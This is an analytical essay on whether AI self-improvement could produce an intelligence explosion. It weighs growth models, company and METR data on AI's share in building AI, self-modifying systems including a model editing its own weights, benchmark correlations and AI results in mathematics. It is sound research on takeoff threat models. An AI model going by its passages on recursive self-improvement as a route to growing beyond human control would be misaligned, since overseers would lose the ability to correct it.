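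How much this supports an explosion depends on the size of the gains. If each stretch of evolution added the same amount of ability, β would be 1, and growth would speed up only if λ were above 1. If each stretch multiplied ability by the same factor, β would be 0, and any positive λ would be enough. We can't tell from fossils which it was. Yudkowsky's evidence also ends at the human level, while the disagreement is about what happens above it.

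Ord asks more generally how the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. If *A* always improves at a positive rate that depends only on *A*, its growth might take any of the following forms.

| Speed of improvement | How *A* grows over time | Infinite by some date? |
|---|---|---|
| shrinks exponentially as *A* rises | like the logarithm of time | no |
| proportional to √*A* | like time squared | no |
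| proportional to *A* | exponentially | no |
| proportional to *A* × log *A* | as a double exponential | no |
| proportional to *A*² | along a hyperbola | yes |

None of these is a complete fizzle. As with McDermott's series, *A* levels off only if the speed of improvement falls to zero at some level. Ord thinks this will probably happen eventually, and possibly well short of any limit on intelligence itself. For example, progress might stop because silicon chips or neural networks can do no better, or because training data lack information about some subjects.

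He also shows that measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth will become infinite, because gains at one level can make up for a shortfall at another. An *r* above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion and an *r* below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is decisive. Thorstad makes the same point about local evidence, but it also counts against anyone who takes present diminishing returns as proof that no explosion will come.

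Ord's own guess is that growth will speed up as AI takes over more of the research, settle into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and eventually level off, which is less dramatic than hyperbolic growth. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he doubts that self-improvement will set off an explosion.

This raises the question of how much growth would justify worry or hope. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They defend both, but argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same criticisms, concedes more. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change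 AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

Most of Thorstad's objections are to growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, so they are much weaker against a claim like this. Ord gives the simplest example, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and this factor never rises. Growth would keep the shape it would have had with human researchers, without amplifying itself any further, but each year would bring a decade of progress.

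## Is designing and training deep-learning systems self-amplifying?

A large speed-up like the one in Ord's example need not involve self-amplification. By late 2026, several AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI helps to build AI. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does or how fast the work goes, and neither is what Chalmers's definition requires.

### Three claims about AI that builds AI

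To use skill at designing and training deep-learning systems as *G*, we have to measure how good a system a designer can produce with fixed computing power, data and human help. Otherwise, we could mistake the effect of extra resources for skill.

People often run together three claims about this skill:

- Share: AI does much of the work of building new AI.
- Speed: the work goes faster because of AI.
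- Amplification: each gain in skill leads to a next gain that is at least as large in proportion.

Only amplification makes *G* self-amplifying, and the claims about share and speed can both be true without it. If AI took over all the work in the earlier series of gains (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) and halved the length of each generation, the gains would arrive twice as fast, but their total would still level off at about 21%. Conversely, a series of 10% gains that took five years each would be slow but would still satisfy strict tracking.

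### The core feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors tried to find out whether amplification is happening yet. They ask when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is close to the comparison that *G* requires, because both hold other resources fixed.

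They distinguish it from the full automation of AI research, which some people (they cite Good) treat as sufficient for an explosion. In their models full automation isn't sufficient, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

Their models centre on what they call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same training compute, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. By one such measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

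Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. This changes how much researchers improve efficiency each year in two ways. It has a direct effect, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and an effect through the core loop, because AI is now more capable. If the direct effect raises yearly improvement by 0.4% and the core loop adds 0.5%, yearly improvement rises by 0.9%. This is less than the 1% rise in efficiency, so percentage growth slows slightly. If the core loop adds 0.7% instead, yearly improvement rises by 1.1% and percentage growth speeds up.

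Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining when the two effects add up to more than 1. The direct effect alone is well below 1 in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, and in studies of software and AI, so the core loop's effect must be large enough to bring the sum above 1. If the sum is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, which is already enough for strict tracking.

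### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and his co-authors rewrite it as the product of three numbers: the return to research, how much research effort responds to better AI, and how much AI capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capabilities respond to efficiency. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. The calculation uses only differences between index scores, so the index's arbitrary zero doesn't affect the result.

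With these values, acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra index point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this condition.

There is almost no direct evidence of how much each point actually raises productivity, so the paper estimates it from the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The paper concludes that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining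 in the near future.

This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. With fixed compute, gaining 16 points would take roughly a 12-fold rise in efficiency. If the return to research is 1, that would require a 12-fold rise in research effort. But estimates of efficiency growth range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. The table holds the growth of research inputs at 3-fold and shows how much research effort would have to rise to gain the 16 points.

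| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 11.7-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 8.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.2-fold |

On the highest estimate of efficiency growth, a fourfold rise in research effort would be enough to reverse the verdict. However, quadrupling each researcher's output would raise research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs computers. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If each input counts in proportion to its cost, as the authors assume, a fourfold rise in researchers' output raises research effort only 1.6-fold, which is too little in every row.

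The rate could also have changed recently without the average showing it. If AI gave researchers no help for the first eight points and the whole fourfold rise came in the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, slightly above the original threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 as a whole than about the newest models. It also combines a staff estimate for Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

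More efficient algorithms may also add little capability unless computing power grows. As an extreme case, suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. Past algorithmic progress has helped more at large scales, but this may be because companies were scaling up and looked for algorithms that suited bigger computers. With a fixed stock of computers, people or AI systems might look for different algorithms.

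### How much of the work AI does

There is plenty of evidence for the claim about share, though most of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is a share of lines in production code, so it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

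Figures for Google show the same distinction. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI on a Chinese technology site, AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed code changes) involve very little human interaction.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, which means doing large parts of it under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

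The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own model to measure it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

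Even if the ratings are right, Claude could lead a large share of the work without making it much faster. Suppose the tasks that Claude led had taken up 26% of researchers' time and now took none. If everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI measures whether its agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, succeed at its researchers' real tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises the company's report of 18 November. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Working alone, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training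 runs, but only 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write code for inference systems, which run trained models.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

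People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the main stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

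One experiment suggests why ideas and judgement might lag behind execution. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

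In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. Two case studies don't establish much in general, but the agents did very well when they had a score to improve and badly when experts judged the quality of their research.

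Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's next step. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher did poorly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, Claude rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

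### How much faster the work goes

Estimates of speed vary widely depending on what people count. The highest and best-known figures come from Anthropic. METR has surveyed technical workers and also spent 11 weeks assessing progress at Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports the assessment's findings.

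| Comparison | Speed-up | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | 8-fold | Anthropic |
| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, median answer of 130 Anthropic research staff | 4-fold | Anthropic, by poll |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI, early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR, by survey |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9-fold | METR |

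Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality, and that the true figure is probably somewhat lower than the fourfold estimate. The figure for the models themselves is the smallest of the three for Anthropic, as we would expect if writing code is only one of several things that limit progress.

The 1.9-fold figure is the strongest evidence that AI research is going faster, because it concerns the quality of the models and comes from outside the company. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR estimates that AI may be responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate uncertain. If it is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. This is only just compatible with Anthropic's own finding of no sustained twofold acceleration.

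But the figure doesn't show amplification. It compares one pace with an earlier one, and a single rise to a higher pace would look the same as the start of a continuing acceleration. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether better models keep raising the pace when other inputs stay fixed, and those inputs have been growing very quickly. According to Infobae, the average OpenAI researcher in October used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. These agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days of labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If progress speeds up while AI labour grows elevenfold, some of the gain comes from the amount of labour rather than greater skill.

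One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring *G*. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so we should not expect real training runs to become 52 times as fast. The comparison with people is more informative, and it shows that people have built systems that are much better than they are at this part of the job.

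AI that improves only one part of designing and training deep-learning systems may bring only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one. Making that process 52 times as efficient cuts the total cost to 51%, which makes training just under twice as efficient overall. Further improvements to the same process can never make training more than twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such bursts "growth spurts". The paper expects AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

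The public training contest on which METR tested its expenditure horizon shows a similar limit. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than for people. Cunningham and a colleague compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then find very little more. This is evidence of diminishing returns to spending more on the same agent. But strict tracking compares agents of different ability, and a better agent might find improvements that these agents missed.

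### Systems that improve themselves

The most direct tests of the loop, though small in scale, are systems that some researchers have built to change their own software or weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks while its method of improving stays the same, and strong self-improvement, in which it also gets better at improving. They classify virtually all current systems as weak and find no deployed system that has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

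Most of these systems leave the underlying model alone and change the software around it, such as its instructions, memory and tools. 虎嗅网 describes two recent examples. AIDE² ran by itself for eight days and found seven improvements. ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0% to 85.6%. That is a large gain for a system whose underlying model didn't change, but it doesn't show whether the improved system would be better at finding the next improvement.

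In a preprint of 16 November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities describe a model that edits its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), they gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace with the usual training tools switched off. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and then had to submit or withdraw it.

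In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5 points, a difference that could have been chance. Three smaller models either made no edit or made themselves worse. The paper has not gone through peer review, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

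Every session began with the original weights. This matters most for the question of amplification, because the model never tried to improve an already improved version of itself and its gains therefore could not build on one another. (虎嗅网 reports improvement over eight consecutive rounds, which does not match the sessions The Rio Times describes.) A second limitation is that the gains were in mathematics. The experiment would bear on *G* only if the edited model were better at editing weights, and better maths scores don't establish that.

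Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This shows impressive skill at modifying networks, but it doesn't meet the takeoff condition, because the result gives no evidence that the small model is a better designer than Astra.

When systems do repeat the process on themselves, the gains usually run out. Zhang and colleagues cite a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, but this stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and may make their answers worse. Systems that keep improving for longer, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, rely on tests that people designed. Models trained on earlier models' output also gradually lose the variety of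 the original data, which can make each generation worse than the last.

Checking proposed changes also takes a lot of resources. 虎嗅网 reports that in a study of the "RSI tax", the resources used by recursive self-improvement, checking made up between 74.8% and 93.6% of the total. If better designers could propose changes without using any resources, but checking took as much as before, the same budget would cover only 1.07 to 1.34 times as many attempts. Greater design skill would help much more if it also reduced the resources needed for checking or produced fewer bad proposals. The same study found that simple alternatives could save about two-thirds of the tokens, the units of text that models process.

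Some of the evidence supports amplification. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field published in September, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. This is strong self-improvement on a small scale. But Wen also concludes that existing studies have not established reliably accelerating self-improvement. A system can get better at improving itself and still make smaller gains each time if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than its skill.

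### Takeoff without strict tracking

The evidence considerably supports the takeoff condition if the system is the whole AI industry, including its people, models and computers. The industry can create a successor to itself that is better at building AI, and METR's 1.9-fold figure suggests that it recently has. People also seem able to create machines that are better than they are at particular parts of the work, such as speeding up training code. It is not yet clear that they can do this for the whole job, because people still choose most of the problems and supply most of the central ideas. There is even less evidence that a single model, working without people, can create a better designer than itself.

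Strict tracking remains essentially untested. The simplest test would give at least two successive designers the same computers, data and human help, and check whether the second can produce a designer better than itself by at least as large a factor as the first can. Mythos Preview did better than the earlier Opus 4 on the same task, but Opus 4 didn't build Mythos Preview on its own, and nobody has measured how good a designer either could produce with fixed resources.

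Companies could run smaller versions of this test. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest randomised trials to measure how much extra capability adds to research productivity. They also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. As CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out, outsiders now depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. For now, the main quantitative evidence on strict tracking is a rough calculation that puts the loop's average strength below the threshold, with signs that it is rising.

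## Does skill at AI design carry over to scientific research?

In the example from Bales and colleagues, self-amplifying skill at designing and training deep-learning systems would lead to an explosion in science only if scientific ability rose with that skill. There is more evidence about this link than about self-amplification, but nearly all of it concerns abilities close to AI design and science, such as writing code and answering exam questions, rather than the two themselves.

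### Two routes

A system that is good at designing AI might itself be a good scientist, or it might only be able to build one (the route through *H′*).

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, illustrates the second route, with people as the designers. No biologist can predict the shape nearly as accurately just by reading the sequence, but a team of people could build a network that can. AlphaFold can't design networks or do any other kind of science. If people can build a specialist that far surpasses them at a scientific task, a better designer could presumably build more and better specialists.

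But AlphaFold's designers had roughly 170,000 protein structures to train it on, which experimenters had worked out over about half a century, and they could test it on newly measured structures that nobody had yet published. In a field with no such archive, even a superb network designer would have little data to train on. Predicting a protein's shape is also only one step in research, because someone still has to decide which proteins are worth studying and what to do with the predictions. Skill at AI design therefore leads to this kind of scientific ability most easily where the data already exist and the results are easy to test.

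### One number predicts most test scores

The nearest thing to evidence on the direct route is how strongly models' scores on different tests correlate. Researchers collect many models' scores on the same tests and calculate how much of the variation a single number per model could account for. This number is called the first factor or first principal component, depending on the method. It would account for about 10% of the variation across ten unrelated tests, and 100% if the tests all measured the same thing perfectly.

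Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) is an early analysis of this kind. More recent ones include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the data behind its Capabilities Index.

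| Source | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting some models at several settings | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

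In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation, so models' abilities seem to go together at least as closely as people's do. The results in the table are not fully independent, because the 75% and 79% figures both use scores from the same public leaderboard. Epoch AI's lower figure may reflect its more varied set of tests, which includes video and games. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

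Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* supports a similar conclusion. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests is 0.73, and tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, are correlated almost as strongly as tests from the same category. This is encouraging for the direct route, since coding is a large part of AI design and mathematics is one of the sciences in which AI has been most active.

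### What the single number leaves out

Zhu measured how much information is lost by using one number. He hid the models' scores on each of four tests of professional work in turn and predicted them from the other eleven tests. A single average score predicted 77% of the variation, and three numbers predicted 81%. This small improvement disappeared when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods, although those fitted the data less well.

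After removing the general factor, Krakauer found a correlation of −0.68 between scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among models of the same general ability, those that are better at programming seem to be worse at science.

However, some of this is an artefact of the method. If the general factor weights five tests about equally, removing it leaves remainders that nearly cancel out for each model. If the remainders also vary about equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whatever the models can do. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pattern among the pairs is more informative than the negative signs. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlated with programming (0.53). With only 19 models, this only tentatively suggests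 that programming and scientific reasoning are partly separate skills.

Epoch AI found a similar division in a different dataset. The second-largest component separated models that are good at agentic work (carrying out long tasks with computer tools) from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The author named it "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised it as the difference between Anthropic's Claude and other models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and without a similar effort in mathematics its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. This is probably the most relevant finding for the example, because agentic coding is close to an AI engineer's daily work. But the component was only borderline significant, and the models that scored highest on it date from 2024 and 2025.

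Even coding is less of a single skill than it appears. *BenchScope* (2026) compares models' results on the individual problems within a test. The first component captures 50.5% of the variation in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench, which covers a wide mix of programming tasks. We should expect lower percentages than in comparisons of whole-test averages, because results on individual problems are noisier. Still, it seems that a model could improve a lot at the programming that AI design needs without improving at the programming that, say, climate science needs.

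### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve many separate abilities individually, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything. The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat any human at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks at once.

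Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not skill at AI design carries over to scientific research, because scores on unrelated skills are correlated when both skills improve over the same period. Suppose that four models are released in each of three years, and that the average score on both a coding test and a science test is 20 in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Each year, one model scores 5 points above average on both tests, one scores 5 below on both, one scores 5 above on coding and 5 below on science, and one does the reverse. The correlation between coding and science scores is zero within any year but 0.96 across all twelve models, and a single number per model captures 98% of the variation in the scores.

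Something like this happens in the real data. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor that Zhu extracted. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every test, the factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no fall. Removing the trend from Krakauer's data lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation among 19 tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

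A moderate correlation remains after both kinds of adjustment. A model that does better in one subject than its size or date would predict tends to do better in others too. It's unclear whether the adjusted or unadjusted figures are more relevant to the argument. Later models have better training methods as well as more computing power, so removing the trend over time also removes real progress, as Zhu points out. If better design raised coding and science together, the adjustment would hide the effect we are looking for.

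Training data are another possible common cause. Krakauer notes that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so abilities may be correlated because models learn them all from the same text. Developers also know which tests people will use to judge their models, and train with those tests in mind. Finally, the tests may be too similar. Ilić and Gignac suspected that this had inflated their figure, so they declined to call their factor general intelligence.

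In the deep world, a system that became a better designer by improving the underlying ability would also become a better scientist, whether or not anyone wanted it to. In the contingent world, this would not happen automatically, but science might still improve by the second route, because a better designer would make each separate ability cheaper to add. Epoch AI expects models in this world to keep improving in all areas for as long as developers can pay for every improvement. Scientific ability would then depend on someone continuing to want it, as happiness does in Chalmers's example.

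Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up. On a set of four tests, it captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's much larger sample, from July 2026, shows little sign that the factor has collapsed.

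### Different levels and different rates

Correlations show whether models rank in the same order on different tests, but not how quickly each ability grows. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares growth directly by estimating time horizons from nine benchmarks in several fields.

In early to mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and scientific question answering, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

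Starting at a lower level matters much less than improving more slowly. If one horizon is a fiftieth of another and both double every four months, the shorter one reaches the longer one's present level in under two years. If instead coding doubles every four months and another ability every 20 months, after five years coding has risen about 33,000-fold and the other ability only 8-fold. Coding would still loosely track the other ability if this continued forever, but an explosion in the other ability would take a long time to arrive.

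Science is among the fast-growing fields in these figures, which measure it by difficult multiple-choice questions, a task very different from running a research project. METR also warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier for developers to train models to do them. In its more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable work in general to vary by several orders of magnitude.

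### The record in mathematics

AI's achievements in research are a better test than exam questions, although many of them are recent and hard to assess. Mathematics has changed the fastest. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution.

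A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, including claimed solutions to well-known open problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its consumer product.

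It is still uncertain how many of the results are correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published at the end of November, reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first failures. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others, and that OpenAI revised 14 more.

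Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. That figure includes only mistakes noticed early, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

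The release also does not describe the model's failures. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 groups answers one of those problems, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them, before subtracting any errors. Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish the unsolved problems too.

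Epoch AI does count failures on its FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 open problems. In the run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of them, or about 3%. The problems and budgets differ from OpenAI's, so we can't conclude much from the gap between 3% and 9%. But in both cases, the systems failed at most of the open problems and occasionally solved one that people had not. Even a 3% success rate could matter a great deal if each attempt is cheap and there are thousands of problems to try.

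This is strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics, but much weaker evidence that this ability comes from skill at AI design. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the model's skill at mathematics and at AI design. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. AI seems to have become productive at mathematics before it became a productive source of ideas about AI, though the two abilities may still improve together from here.

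### The record in the laboratory

Elsewhere in science, it is often harder to tell what the AI contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have made a useful contribution, but if a model starts with a laboratory's findings, we can't tell from the discovery alone how much of the scientific ability was the model's own.

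Such disputes are harder to settle in biology than in mathematics. A new proof that a computer has checked is valid no matter who had the idea. But a claim about an enzyme depends on measurements, and the people who made them did much of the science.

A randomised trial with 153 participants tested whether AI can help people with no laboratory experience to do biology. About four of the participants with access to AI models (5.2%) and about five of those without (6.6%) completed the full set of tasks. The trial shows no benefit from AI, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a benefit.

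The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what current models could do. It measured something narrower than scientific ability, since a novice with excellent advice may still fail to grow cells because of unsteady hands. For the generalised argument, the trial is mainly a reminder that much of laboratory science is physical skill, which a model can describe but can't pass on in a conversation.

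### Why the link may depend on the field

AI design is more like mathematics than like most laboratory sciences, because a computer can often check the work. A designer of neural networks can test an idea on a computer and get a score, sometimes within minutes, and a mathematician using Lean can often find out quickly whether a proof works. Fast checking lets a system make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. It also lets developers train a model by rewarding answers that pass. We should therefore expect skill at AI design to carry over best to subjects where a computer can do the checking.

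OpenAI's claims from later in October show how fast formalisation can be. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, on 18 October the company's models produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how far waves can concentrate, and they formalised it in Lean the next day. They also took a day to formalise their claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. Independent review will take much longer.

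Checking by computer doesn't remove every bottleneck, even in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean can check the proof it is given, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem and the argument match those in the paper.

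People also have to understand the results to build on them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. This matters less if other AI systems will be building on the results. A long chain of results that only machines can follow might still count as an explosion in mathematics, though it would be of limited use to mathematicians.

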